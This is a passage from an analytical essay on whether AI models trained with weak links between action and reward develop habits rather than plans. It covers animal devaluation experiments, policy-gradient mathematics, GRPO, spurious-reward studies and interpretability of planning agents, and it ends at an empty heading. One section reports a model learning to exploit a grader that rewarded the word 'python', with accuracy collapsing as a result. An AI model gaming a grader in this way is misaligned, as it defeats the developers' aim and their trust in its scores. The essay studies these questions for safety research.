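Psychologists have found it surprisingly hard to produce habits in people through repetition in the laboratory. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained people to press keys for two snacks, then let each person eat one of the snacks until they were full. People who had trained for three days kept responding for the unwanted snack more than people who had trained for one. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues reported five failed attempts of their own to show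 such an effect of extensive training in humans, and wrote that the 2009 experiment was still the only published one to have shown it.

In one of them, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks. A white rectangle on the left of a screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, and pressing the left pedal cancelled it. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the participants that no more shocks would come there. The group with more practice was no more likely to keep pressing the pedal on that side, as it should have been if practice builds habits. Extra training also failed to produce stronger habits when De Wit and colleagues used loud noises instead of shocks, in a task where they told people that some rewards had lost their value, and in two attempts at Tricomi's own task.

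Small samples are probably not the whole explanation. Tricomi's result was large enough that groups of eight should have reproduced it, and de Wit and colleagues used at least 24. The training may also have been too short, at least in the shock experiment, which used 33 trials, compared with hundreds of rewarded presses for a rat. Alternatively, Bouton suggests that the training may have produced habits, but something about the test may have switched people back to acting on their goals.

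These experiments varied the amount of practice, not the contingency, so they don't test the first premise directly. *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation between response rate* comes closer, and found that people respond more on ratio schedules than on interval schedules with matched rewards. But people who respond more are not necessarily more goal-directed. De Wit and colleagues' failures do suggest that habits in the psychologists' sense are harder to induce in people than the work on rats implies. That is a reason for caution about applying the rat results to AI systems, which differ from rats far more than people do.

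### What a habitual rat still knows

Bouton's laboratory has shown several ways to make a rat's habitual lever-pressing goal-directed again without teaching it anything more about the lever. This suggests that even when a rat keeps pressing for pellets that disgust it, it still knows what the lever does.

One is surprise. Bouton, Broomer and colleagues (2020), in *Unexpected food outcomes can return a habit to goal-directed action*, trained rats to press a lever for pellets until it became a habit, then made some of them averse to the pellets. In an ordinary test, the aversion had no effect on pressing. But when other rats got an unexpected half-hour meal of a different pellet in their home cage just before the test, those with the aversion pressed less than those without it. The meal can't have taught them that the lever produced the disgusting pellet, so they must have known that already.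 In a related experiment, a single session in which the lever produced a different kind of pellet also made the habit goal-directed again.

A change of place can also restore goal-directed control. In *Renewal of goal direction with a context change after habit learning* (2020), Steinfeld and Bouton trained rats to press a lever for pellets, a little in one box and then much more in another. They made the pellets repulsive in both boxes. The rats still pressed out of habit in the second box, but in the first they pressed less because of their aversion to the pellets. In another experiment, pressing also became goal-directed again in a third box, where the rats had never pressed the lever before.

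Bouton compares this to extinction. A rat that stops pressing a lever because it no longer produces a reward hasn't forgotten how the lever used to work, and its pressing often returns in a new place. Bouton argues that habit similarly suppresses goal-directed control in the setting where the habit formed but doesn't erase it. This conflicts with Perez and Dickinson's model, in which, as Bouton reads it, habit does erase knowledge of the action. The evidence for recovery comes mostly from one laboratory, though several of its experiments found consistent results using different manipulations.

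An animal can even look habitual without having any habits. *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* (Garrett, Allan and Daw, 2023) simulates a devaluation experiment with a purely model-based agent, which plans every action. An action might have different consequences in different situations, so the agent has to work out which rules currently apply. It groups its experiences into situations using cues such as the surroundings and whether a lever is present, and learns a separate model of what leads to what in each.

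In the simulation, the agent first learns that pressing the lever leads to food and that eating the food is pleasant. Then it eats the food with no lever around and becomes ill. If it becomes ill in different surroundings, it can infer that the food causes illness there but is still fine where the lever is. When the lever returns, the agent looks ahead, expects a pleasant meal and presses. Illness in the training surroundings clearly reduced pressing, while illness in different surroundings had no detectable effect. This continued pressing, which looks like a habit, also emerged after overtraining.

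Psychologists usually check that devaluation has worked by offering the animal the food. If it refuses to eat but keeps pressing the lever, they take the pressing to be habit. Garrett and colleagues' agent could show the same pattern. It refuses food offered without a lever because that situation resembles the occasions when it became ill, but it still presses the lever for food.

The simulation shows that the devaluation test can't rule out planning by itself. An agent may keep responding because it has stopped considering the outcome, or because it considers the outcome and thinks the devaluation doesn't apply in its current setting. But a simulation can't show that real rats reason in the second way, and the simplest version of that explanation doesn't fit all of Bouton's results. Steinfeld and Bouton made their rats ill in every box they used for testing, so the rats couldn't have concluded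 from the surroundings alone that the pellets were safe in one box and not in another.

An animal that fails the devaluation test may still know what its action produces. Bouton's rats kept that knowledge the whole time they were pressing the lever out of habit, and giving them an unexpected meal or putting them in an unfamiliar box made them act on it.

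## What a learning algorithm does when reward barely depends on action

The optimistic argument also works only if a loose contingency affects neural networks roughly as it supposedly affects rats. For policy-gradient methods, we can work out much of this on paper, because the rule for updating the weights is a short formula that includes the contingency.

### The average update is a covariance

Suppose a model chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, which depends on its weights, and that this action earns an average reward of $r(a)$. The model's overall average reward is

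$$V = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a)$$

The gradient of $V$, written $\nabla V$, is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the average reward fastest. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla V = \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a)\, \nabla \log \pi(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R\, \nabla \log \pi(a)\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward on a single attempt. An algorithm can estimate this average by letting the model try things. After each attempt, it works out which change to the weights would make that action more likely, and multiplies the change by the reward.

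The probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. Averaged over the model's own choices, $\nabla \log \pi(a)$ therefore comes to exactly zero. A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, and here the second part vanishes:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{update}] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(R,\ \nabla \log \pi(a)\big)$$

For the same reason, subtracting a fixed baseline from every reward doesn't change the average update, though it can make individual updates less noisy.

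If the reward doesn't depend on the action at all, the covariance is zero, and so is the average update. The size of the reward makes no difference, so a model that gets 1 on every attempt learns no more, on average, than one that always gets 0.

The policy-gradient rule differs from Perez and Dickinson's theory of rats, in which a weak correlation between pressing and reward limits goal-directed control while prompt reward still builds habit. Under the policy-gradient rule, all learning depends on a single covariance and shrinks when that covariance does.

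### A tight link and a loose one

A model chooses between actions A and B with equal probability. A single weight $z$ controls the choice, and raising $z$ makes A more likely. At equal probabilities, $\nabla \log \pi$ is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 turns a reward of 1 into +0.5 and a reward of 0 into −0.5. The update multiplies this result by $\nabla \log \pi$, so every attempt moves $z$ up or down by 0.25, before scaling by a small step size.

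In the tight case, action A earns the reward 90% of the time and action B 10%. In the loose case, A earns it 55% of the time and B 45%.

| Action | Reward | Push on $z$ | How often, tight link | How often, loose link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.25 | 45% | 27.5% |
| A | 0 | −0.25 | 5% | 22.5% |
| B | 1 | −0.25 | 5% | 22.5% |
| B | 0 | +0.25 | 45% | 27.5% |

The average push is 0.2 per attempt with the tight link and 0.025 with the loose one. The loose case is also noisier, because nearly half its pushes go the wrong way. The standard deviation of a single push is 0.15 in the tight case and about 0.249 in the loose case. Averaging over $n$ attempts improves the ratio of signal to noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so to match the tight case the loose one needs

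$$\left(\frac{0.2/0.15}{0.025/0.249}\right)^2 \approx 176$$

times as many attempts. What the model could learn from ten attempts with the tight link would take about 1,760 with the loose one.

Both links push towards A, though. For a network with billions of weights instead of one, the average update in the two-action case is

$$(r_A - r_B)\, \nabla \pi(A)$$

and the reward chances enter only through the gap $r_A - r_B$, which is 0.8 or 0.1. Loosening the link divides the average change in every weight by the same eight. If the tight reward would strengthen some mixture of routine and planning, the loose reward strengthens the same mixture more slowly. Nothing in the formula picks out habit.

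If training loosens the link for some tasks and not others, the tasks with a tight link will dominate what the model learns. Training budgets are also limited, so a model that learns 176 times more slowly may not learn much. Many training runs include a penalty for drifting away from the starting model (a KL penalty), and a loose link then affects where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1 and the model starts at fifty-fifty, the best trade-off is to choose A over 99.9% of the time with the tight link but only about 73% of the time with the loose one. The model trained with the loose link stays closer to the starting model, which could be one that plans.

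### Learning from a group of attempts

A common way to train language models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes its baseline from the model's other attempts at the same problem. As Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, set it out, the model writes a group of responses to one prompt, a grader scores each, and the algorithm computes an "advantage" for response $i$:

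$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean of the group's rewards}}{\text{standard deviation of the group's rewards}}$$

The algorithm makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The correct ones get an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58.

If all eight attempts in a group are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, note that such groups give no gradient and are common even when the grader makes no mistakes. A model that succeeds 95% of the time will get all eight right in about two-thirds of its groups (0.95^8 ≈ 0.66).

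In Bouton's experiments, rats formed habits when reward became predictable, after hundreds of rewarded presses. GRPO works in nearly the opposite way, because once success is certain, further successes stop strengthening the behaviour. A model trained with GRPO may still end up with fixed routines, but overtraining on a guaranteed reward would not produce them.

### Noise, delay, saturation and independence

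"Loose" could describe several kinds of training, and they have different effects on the update.

Noisy grading is the kind that researchers have studied most. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model a grader that sometimes fails good answers and passes bad ones. They find that the push towards good answers is proportional to

$$J = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{good answer}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{bad answer})$$

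$J$ has the same form as the contingency $\Delta P$, which psychologists use to measure how much pressing a lever changes an animal's chance of getting a food pellet. A grader that passes 80% of good answers and 10% of bad ones has a $J$ of 0.7. If $J$ is positive, the model improves, and noise mainly affects how long that takes. If $J$ is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. When Rad and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to write Python with deliberately corrupted grades, its accuracy followed this pattern. The theory also implies that training can't strengthen an answer the model never produces, however reliable the grader is.

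Models can tolerate a lot of this noise. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which the grades were wrong for 40% of questions, which makes $J$ only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the grades were right. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when just 30% of the grades were wrong, although the theory predicts slow learning in that case, so factors other than $J$ clearly matter.

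Grading errors that the model can trigger can create a tight link between reward and the wrong behaviour. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi also review, the grader wrongly rewarded answers to arithmetic problems if they contained the word "python". The share of problems the model solved on its first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The reward depended heavily on whether the model wrote "python", though a developer might have considered the grader loose because its rewards were a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Careless grading of this kind therefore doesn't support the optimistic argument.

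When reward is delayed, the algorithm can have trouble identifying which part of a response earned it, even if the contingency is perfect. A language model may write thousands of tokens (short pieces of text) before its answer is graded. Chen and colleagues point out that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. If one early decision made the answer correct, the algorithm also strengthens every irrelevant word around it. The same words will also appear in failed responses, where the algorithm weakens them, so these effects tend to cancel, but only over many attempts.

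Closeness in time doesn't matter here as it does for rats, because GRPO gives the first token as much credit as the last.

Interval schedules are closest to a reward that saturates, meaning that some effort earns most of it and more effort adds little. Suppose a policy-gradient learner replaced the rat and chose between 30 and 60 presses a minute. By Baum's formulas, the interval schedule would yield about 0.97 and 0.98 pellets a minute. Because pellets arrive at random times, the learner would need roughly 30,000 minutes at each rate to tell those averages apart with reasonable confidence, compared with about eight minutes on the ratio schedule. It would still learn very quickly that pressing earns more than not pressing. Saturating reward therefore teaches a model to do the task but gives it little information about how hard to try, so even a small penalty on effort can determine how hard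 it tries.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if two attempts score exactly 0.97 and 0.98, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 1.5 and 3. A small difference in reward therefore slows GRPO only if it is small compared with the random variation in reward. Developers who score quality precisely may be training on a tight link between action and reward even if all the scores are near the top.

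When reward is independent of the action, the average update is zero, but individual updates are not, so the weights wander. Chen and colleagues calculate that random rewards can also change how varied a model's behaviour is. With two actions and no limit on the size of updates, a model that starts out choosing one action between 17.6% and 82.4% of the time tends to favour one action more strongly, while a model that starts outside that range tends to favour one less strongly. The effect of each update is small, and the rewards carry no information about which action is better.

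### Training language models on random rewards

Random rewards raised one model's mathematics score, though on this account they shouldn't teach a model mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards unrelated to its answers, and its score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama3 and OLMo2, from other developers, often gained nothing from random rewards.

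Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can move in one update. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise by 10 percentage points, while a token with a probability of 1% can rise by only 0.2 points. This could favour whatever the model already tends to do. The Qwen model tended to reason by writing computer code, even though it couldn't run the code. During training on these uninformative rewards, the share of its answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%.

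Chen and colleagues doubt this explanation. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved when they turned it off. They argue that clipping makes the model's choices less random but contributes almost nothing to what it learns. They think random rewards do less damage to a model that is already mostly right because it gives few wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance.

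Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems in training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It never did this on a newer set of problems. Wu and colleagues then trained it on arithmetic problems generated after its release. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, but random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain.

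Factors other than memorisation could also inflate the result. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain came from the model getting used to the format of the prompts. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that to support a claim of better reasoning, a trained model should at least beat what the original model can do with ordinary prompting. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the trained Qwen model's retrieval of memorised answers to particular layers. By strengthening or weakening certain neurons there, they could raise or lower the model's reliance on memorised answers.

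Still, memorisation can't explain all the gains from random rewards. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found large gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They used copies of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training. One copy, saved soon after the developers switched to more specialised material, started at 13.5% accuracy. Random rewards raised this by an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, but most of the gain came from four runs, which ended between 59% and 77.5%. Results also varied erratically across the twelve copies saved after the switch, with average changes between −11.8 and +26.8 points.

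Mao and colleagues ran a further experiment to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the responses it was trained on. They took a copy from just before the switch and one from just after it, and trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards. The later copy gained more on average whichever copy had written the responses (4.5 points compared with 0.6 for one set, and 13.7 compared with 2.9 for the other). Something about the later copy made it easier to improve, and Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for the difference because the lucky responses were the same for both.

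Another test replaced the questions with strings of random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a maths problem, training with random rewards raised one copy's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

These gains are consistent with the derivation. The average over possible updates to the weights is zero, but the updates in any one run won't cancel exactly. Equal and opposite changes in the weights also need not produce equal and opposite changes in accuracy. A model at 13.5% has much more room to improve than to get worse, so random drift in the weights might be enough to raise its average score.

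Gupta and Joshi regard the dispute as open. I think the findings best fit the view that random rewards can bring out something the model could already nearly do. Yan and colleagues' cleanest test provides some support for this, because the model improved slightly on much the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

The extra code-writing in the Qwen model is the most suggestive result for the optimistic argument, because a routine became more common even though the rewards did not favor it. However, nobody checked whether the model would have dropped the routine if it had stopped being useful, so there is no evidence that it was a habit in the psychologists' sense. And if random rewards amplify whatever a model already tends to do, they could amplify a tendency to plan as easily as a tendency to write code.

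### Twin models with and without control

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) tested the effect of contingency more directly, using a design from animal psychology. In a 1967 experiment by Seligman and Maier, one dog of each pair could end electric shocks by pressing a panel. Its yoked partner got the same shocks but could not end them. When both dogs could later escape shocks by jumping a barrier, most of the yoked dogs failed to learn to do so. Paired dogs always differ in other ways too, a problem that language models can avoid because two copies of a model can start out identical.

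Schulz used copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and a game in which the model answers A or B twice. Schulz had first taught the model to answer B and then A. The twins then went through 64 updates, each based on eight plays of the game:

- One twin had control. It earned a reward 90% of the time after answering B then A, and 10% of the time after anything else.
- The yoked twin got exactly the rewards that the first twin got, in the same order, whatever it answered.
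- Both paid a cost of 0.2 whenever their first answer was B.

Over eight pairs, the twins with control gave the rewarded sequence in 4,039 of 4,096 plays. The yoked twins gave it in 634, and in 2,369 plays they answered A both times, which avoided the penalty. They had started with a well-trained routine and kept receiving plenty of reward, but the routine mostly disappeared. Their actions no longer affected the reward but still affected the penalty, so the penalty shaped their behaviour.

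Schulz then trained both twins on a similar game with new answer symbols and measured how fast each improved from its own starting point, scoring them by average reward minus the cost. The twins with control gained an average of 4.02 points more than the yoked twins and were ahead in all eight pairs. The advantage was only in speed, since both groups reached about the same level after 16 updates. Schulz found similar advantages with other starting models and with a model about three times as large.

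This could mean that having control helped or that lacking it did harm. To find out which, Schulz trained extra copies that learned nothing from rewards and received only a practice exercise that all the copies shared. The extra copies learned the new game about as fast as the yoked copies, while the copies with control gained 3.81 points more than the extra copies. So lacking control did little or no harm, unlike in the dogs.

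However, the twins with control had also practised different answers. Another set of copies, which imitated those answers without receiving the individual rewards, gained 3.35 points over the no-reward copies, so practising those answers could explain most of the benefit.

Experiment 2 removed this difference by fixing the answers in advance. Both twins trained on the same answers in the same order and received two rewards in every batch of eight plays. One twin's rewards always came after B then A, while the other's came on plays chosen without regard to the answers. The new task also differed more from the old one than before, with three options and three answers in a row, and this time the copies learned from correct answers instead of rewards. The twin whose rewards had depended on its answers learned faster in all 16 pairs, by an average of 8.67 points.

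The covariance formula may explain why. Successive updates push the weights in a consistent direction when rewards depend on the answers, but in different directions when they don't. Schulz leaves open whether contingency itself matters or whether any consistent training would work as well. Schulz also suggests, but hasn't tested, that noisy graders might slow a model's learning in its next round of training, though less than rewards unrelated to its answers do. The experiments used small models, trained only some of their weights, and compared rewards that depended on the answers with rewards that didn't depend on them at all.

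Schulz's experiments measured how quickly a model learns from further training, and they didn't test for habits either. A devaluation test would freeze the model's weights and check whether it stops answering B then A once the outcome is worthless. A model that learns quickly from new rewards could still fail that test.

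## Whether a trained network has separate habit and goal mechanisms

Psychologists usually suppose that when a rat's lever-pressing becomes a habit, one system in its brain has taken over from another. In Perez and Dickinson's theory, a loose link between action and reward causes this by weakening the goal-directed system while the habit system continues to operate. The policy-gradient formula includes no such shift between systems, because a looser link only makes it strengthen the same behaviour more slowly. Loose training could move a neural network from goals to habits only if the network had two mechanisms and the looseness of the link changed how much each one controlled.

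### Two systems in the brain

Some of the best evidence for separate habit and goal systems in animals comes from switching off parts of the brain. *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* (Miller, Ludvig and colleagues) cites experiments in which inactivating particular regions of the striatum or prefrontal cortex made behaviour more habitual or more goal-directed. If inactivating one region makes a rat ignore devaluation, and inactivating another makes a habitual rat respond to it again, a single mechanism that only works better or worse can't easily explain both results.

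*Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* argues that people also have separate habit and goal systems, which interact. *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* challenges the two-system view. It simulates an animal's behaviour as one network of linked responses, in which structural changes produce both goal-directed behaviour and habit. The simulation reproduces results from animal experiments. A model like this would still have to account for the inactivation studies, but it shows that an experimenter can see both patterns of behaviour in something that has only one mechanism.

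### Habits that store no values

Researchers often treat goal-directed action as model-based planning and habit as model-free learning. *Model-Based and Model-Free Social Cognition* does so because a model-free learner's stored values do not reflect what an action would lead to now.

This translation seems to support the optimistic argument, because GRPO and most other methods for training language models with rewards are model-free. If model-free learning produces habits, these models may already act out of habit.

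However, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, argue that habits may involve no values at all. A model-free learner still prefers the action that it expects to bring more reward. In their model of habit, an action becomes stronger because the animal has recently taken it, whatever happened next. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* uses the same rule, which is roughly

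$$H_{\text{new}} = H_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(A - H_{\text{old}})$$

where $H$ is the strength of the habit, $\alpha$ is a learning rate and $A$ is the maximum strength. With a maximum of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, a new habit has a strength of 0.1 after one repetition, 0.65 after ten and 0.96 after thirty. Reward doesn't appear in the formula.

Reward still matters indirectly, because the goal-directed system influences which actions the animal repeats. In a simulation that Miller, Ludvig and colleagues describe, action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is. After 1,000 trials, the reward probabilities swap. The goal-directed system soon assigns B a higher value, but the habit system keeps favouring A until the simulated animal has been choosing B consistently, long after the swap. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig report that their model reproduces insensitivity to devaluation and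 the effect of reward schedules on how fast habits form.

The brain evidence also fits the usual translation badly. According to Miller and colleagues, model-based and model-free calculations tend to use overlapping brain regions, mostly ones involved in goal-directed behaviour. They suggest that both kinds of calculation may belong to the goal-directed system.

Researchers haven't settled whether model-free learning explains habits. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* also argues that it doesn't capture the way habits ignore outcomes, because model-free learning is itself learning from outcomes, as when a dog obeys because it has been given treats for obeying. But *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* found one habit-like pattern in people that model-free learning explained best. Another pattern fitted people who planned but chose whole sequences of actions instead of one action at a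 time. Someone could look habitual in the middle of a sequence because they had already planned it.

If Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig are right, an algorithm can be model-free without forming habits. Policy-gradient methods, for example, don't on average strengthen an action just because the model keeps taking it.

### Planning without a built-in planner

A network trained by a model-free method may still learn to plan. Some early evidence for this came from the two-step task, which psychologists designed to distinguish planners from model-free learners.

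A simple example has two buttons and two rooms. Button 1 leads to room 1 on 80% of presses and to room 2 on the rest, and button 2 does the reverse. Each room gives a reward with a probability that changes from time to time. If a model-free learner presses button 1, happens to land in room 2 and gets a reward, it becomes more likely to press button 1 again, because that is what it did before the reward. A planner in the same position becomes more likely to press button 2, because button 2 usually leads to room 2.

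Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on this task. The training algorithm was model-free, but each network received its previous action and reward as inputs. Wang and colleagues then froze the weights and tested the networks, which switched buttons as a planner would. With their weights frozen, the networks must have been adjusting their choices through their memory. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) had already reported a similar result on a version of the task designed to give planning a bigger advantage.

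But a network that chooses like a planner may not be planning. Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained recurrent networks on the same kind of task and compared several explanations of their choices. A "latent-state" account fit the trial-by-trial choices better than model-based planning did, and more training brought the networks closer to it. Such a network infers which hidden situation it is in, such as "room 2 is the good one at the moment", and can then press the button that goes with that situation without looking ahead to where the button leads.

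*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) found something similar in a simpler task. The goal was at the left or right end of a corridor. Agents searched for it in the first episode and went straight to it in the second, apparently because they carried over a belief about which version of the task they faced.

These networks are hard to classify as habitual or goal-directed. Unlike an ordinary habit, they respond to a change in reward without further training. But if someone swapped where the two buttons led, a network that had learned only which button suits which situation might keep pressing the wrong one.

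### Finding plans inside a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) have stronger evidence in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, because they looked directly for plans. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning ahead helps. The agent learned by a model-free method over 250 million moves, with no built-in model of the game or procedure for searching through moves.

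Bush and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square, one kind of probe predicted whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. Both kinds predicted far better from the agent's activity than from the board, so the agent was representing its own future moves.

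Across the whole board, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some examples, the agent started with an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, its routes became more accurate.

The agent might still have represented these routes without using them. To check, Bush and colleagues made puzzles with a short solution and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They then edited its internal activity to remove the short route and suggest the start of the long one. This table gives the share of attempts in which the agent took the long route after edits to the last of its three layers:

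| What the edit tried to change | Edit based on the probes | Random edit of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Edits to the first layer redirected boxes less reliably (56.2%, compared with 31.5% for random edits). Overall, though, the results are good evidence that the agent acted on its plans. The internal routes also emerged in training at about the same time as the agent's ability to solve more puzzles when given extra time to think. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

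The Sokoban agent also shows a problem with the premise that an outcome-insensitive policy doesn't reason from goals to means. Suppose that solving puzzles became worthless after training. The agent would go on solving them, because its weights are fixed and its input contains no information about the change. In a devaluation test this would look like habit, even though the agent was planning its moves. Garrett and colleagues' simulated planner kept pressing its lever for a different reason, which was that it still estimated the food to be good.

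### An agent that may run on reflexes

Not every trained agent seems to plan. An exploratory project looked for goals inside an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The player must survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools, and earns rewards for increasingly difficult achievements. The agent was a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, with about 5 million weights. It learned by a model-free method over a billion steps.

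The aim was to find where the agent represented its current goal and then change that goal. Probes could predict a range of possible goals from the agent's activity, but probes given only its observations did about as well. Adding the probes' directions to the agent's activity didn't make it pursue other goals.

Changing the weights worked better. The project retrained copies of the agent to pursue single objectives, such as killing cows, then transplanted some of the retrained weights into the original. Transplanting 500 to 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the total) was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new objective. The write-up interprets this as evidence of reflexes tied to particular goals, which a small change can strengthen, with no sign of a general planner that could accept any goal.

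These results are tentative because the probes could detect only information that the network stored in a fairly simple form. Retraining may also have taught the copies something new, in which case the transplant would show how easily an agent can learn an objective rather than what it had already learned. The write-up describes the evidence on goal-related information as inconclusive.

If the interpretation is right, making reward depend on real achievements doesn't guarantee planning, and the task may matter more. In Craftax, the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the best next action obvious, so an agent can do well with good reflexes, whereas in Sokoban an obvious push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The two agents also had different architectures, so the comparison can't show that the task caused the difference. Even so, for the optimist, training on tasks that don't reward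 looking ahead is a more plausible route to habit-like AI than a loose link between action and reward.

The transplant result is less reassuring about the safety of such an agent. If changing less than 1% of its weights can give a set of reflexes a new objective, its lack of a general planner doesn't prevent someone from giving it a harmful one.

### Learning to pursue goals by imitation

A language model can also learn goal-directed behaviour before it receives any reward. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of text, much of it by or about people trying to achieve things. Reward contingency has no role at this stage, because the model learns from other people's actions rather than from the results of its own.

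The mathematics resembles the earlier derivation. Return to the model that chooses between A and B with equal probability, where $\nabla \log \pi$ is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Suppose that the model now learns by imitating people, who choose A 90% of the time. The average push is then

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times (-0.5) = 0.4$$

which is twice the push from the tight reward link in the earlier example. The model becomes more likely to choose A without anyone checking whether A was a good idea.

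Imitation is in one way closer to value-free habit than reinforcement learning is, since it strengthens an action simply because somebody took it. Yet imitation doesn't have to produce a simple habit. Suppose a model has read many stories in which someone takes the train to a meeting. In a new story the train is cancelled, and the passenger notices a bus. To predict well what happens next, the model needs to have learned more than that people board trains. It needs something like the passenger's own reasoning, in which the passenger wants to reach the meeting and so looks for another way to get there.

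*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) described the two-step task to GPT-3, an early large language model, in written prompts and had it make 20 rounds of choices in each simulation. GPT-3's choices followed the pattern expected of a planner, while people typically show a mixture of planning and model-free learning. This suggests that a model can look like a planner on this test without being trained on the task's rewards. It doesn't establish that GPT-3 planned, because Ji-An and Mattar's networks produced much the same pattern in another way, and GPT-3 may have read about the task.

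Goals that a model imitates might be less dangerous than goals of its own. The goal of reaching a meeting belongs to the passenger in the story, and if the next story is about someone trying to avoid a meeting, the model should predict that person's behavior instead. Making the model more capable should make it better at predicting people, not better at getting them what they want. It would have no special reason to acquire a kind of resource that nobody in its training data had encountered, unless it predicted that a person would.

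But people seek money and influence, so an accurate imitator will sometimes do the same. More importantly, once a model can work out how to achieve other people's goals, later training could lead it to use that ability for a goal of its own.

### Simplicity as a substitute for a habit system

The optimist could look for another pressure that gives networks habits. Simplicity is a reasonable candidate, because a fixed routine can be easier to store than the ability to work out what to do.

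*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) builds an agent on this principle. One recurrent network holds a default policy, and training penalises it for complexity. Another holds a control policy, and training penalises it for departing from the default. Alongside the reward, the agent is therefore trying to keep down

$$\text{complexity of the default} + \text{departures from the default}$$

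If the complexity penalty is very strong, the default becomes almost random and the control policy has to override it constantly, which takes a lot of resources. A default that covered every situation would take a lot of storage. The agent does best when the default handles common situations and the control policy handles the exceptions.

During training, the networks develop a division of work that nobody specified. The simulations reproduce several findings from psychology, including the tendency to repeat past actions and to avoid tasks that require a lot of control. So machines can develop something a lot like a habit system. In this case, though, it comes from a separate pathway that engineers built in and put under pressure to stay simple, not from a loose link between action and reward.

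Many language models are trained with a similar-looking penalty that keeps them close to their starting model. It doesn't favour routines in the same way, because the starting model isn't simple and may already be able to plan.

A general preference for simplicity could also favour planning over habit. Suppose each task needs its own routine, which takes one unit of storage, and a general planner takes 50 units. Routines are then simpler for 20 tasks, but the planner is simpler for 200. Companies want language models to handle a huge range of tasks, so simplicity may not favour routines for long.

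Habitual and goal-directed behaviour can also share most of their mechanisms. Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Habits and Goals in Synergy*, trained a simulated robot whose actions depend on an internal variable they call its intention. For habitual behaviour, the robot draws the intention from a fixed distribution that contains no information about a goal. For goal-directed behaviour, it searches for an intention that it predicts will lead to the goal. In both cases, the same policy network turns the intention into movement.

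The robot learns habitual behaviour from rewards while also learning to predict what it will see next. It can then pursue new goals without further training. This is a problem for the optimistic argument, because a developer who tested only the habitual mode would see a robot with no goal, even though it already had most of what it needed to pursue one.

### What separate mechanisms would look like in a language model

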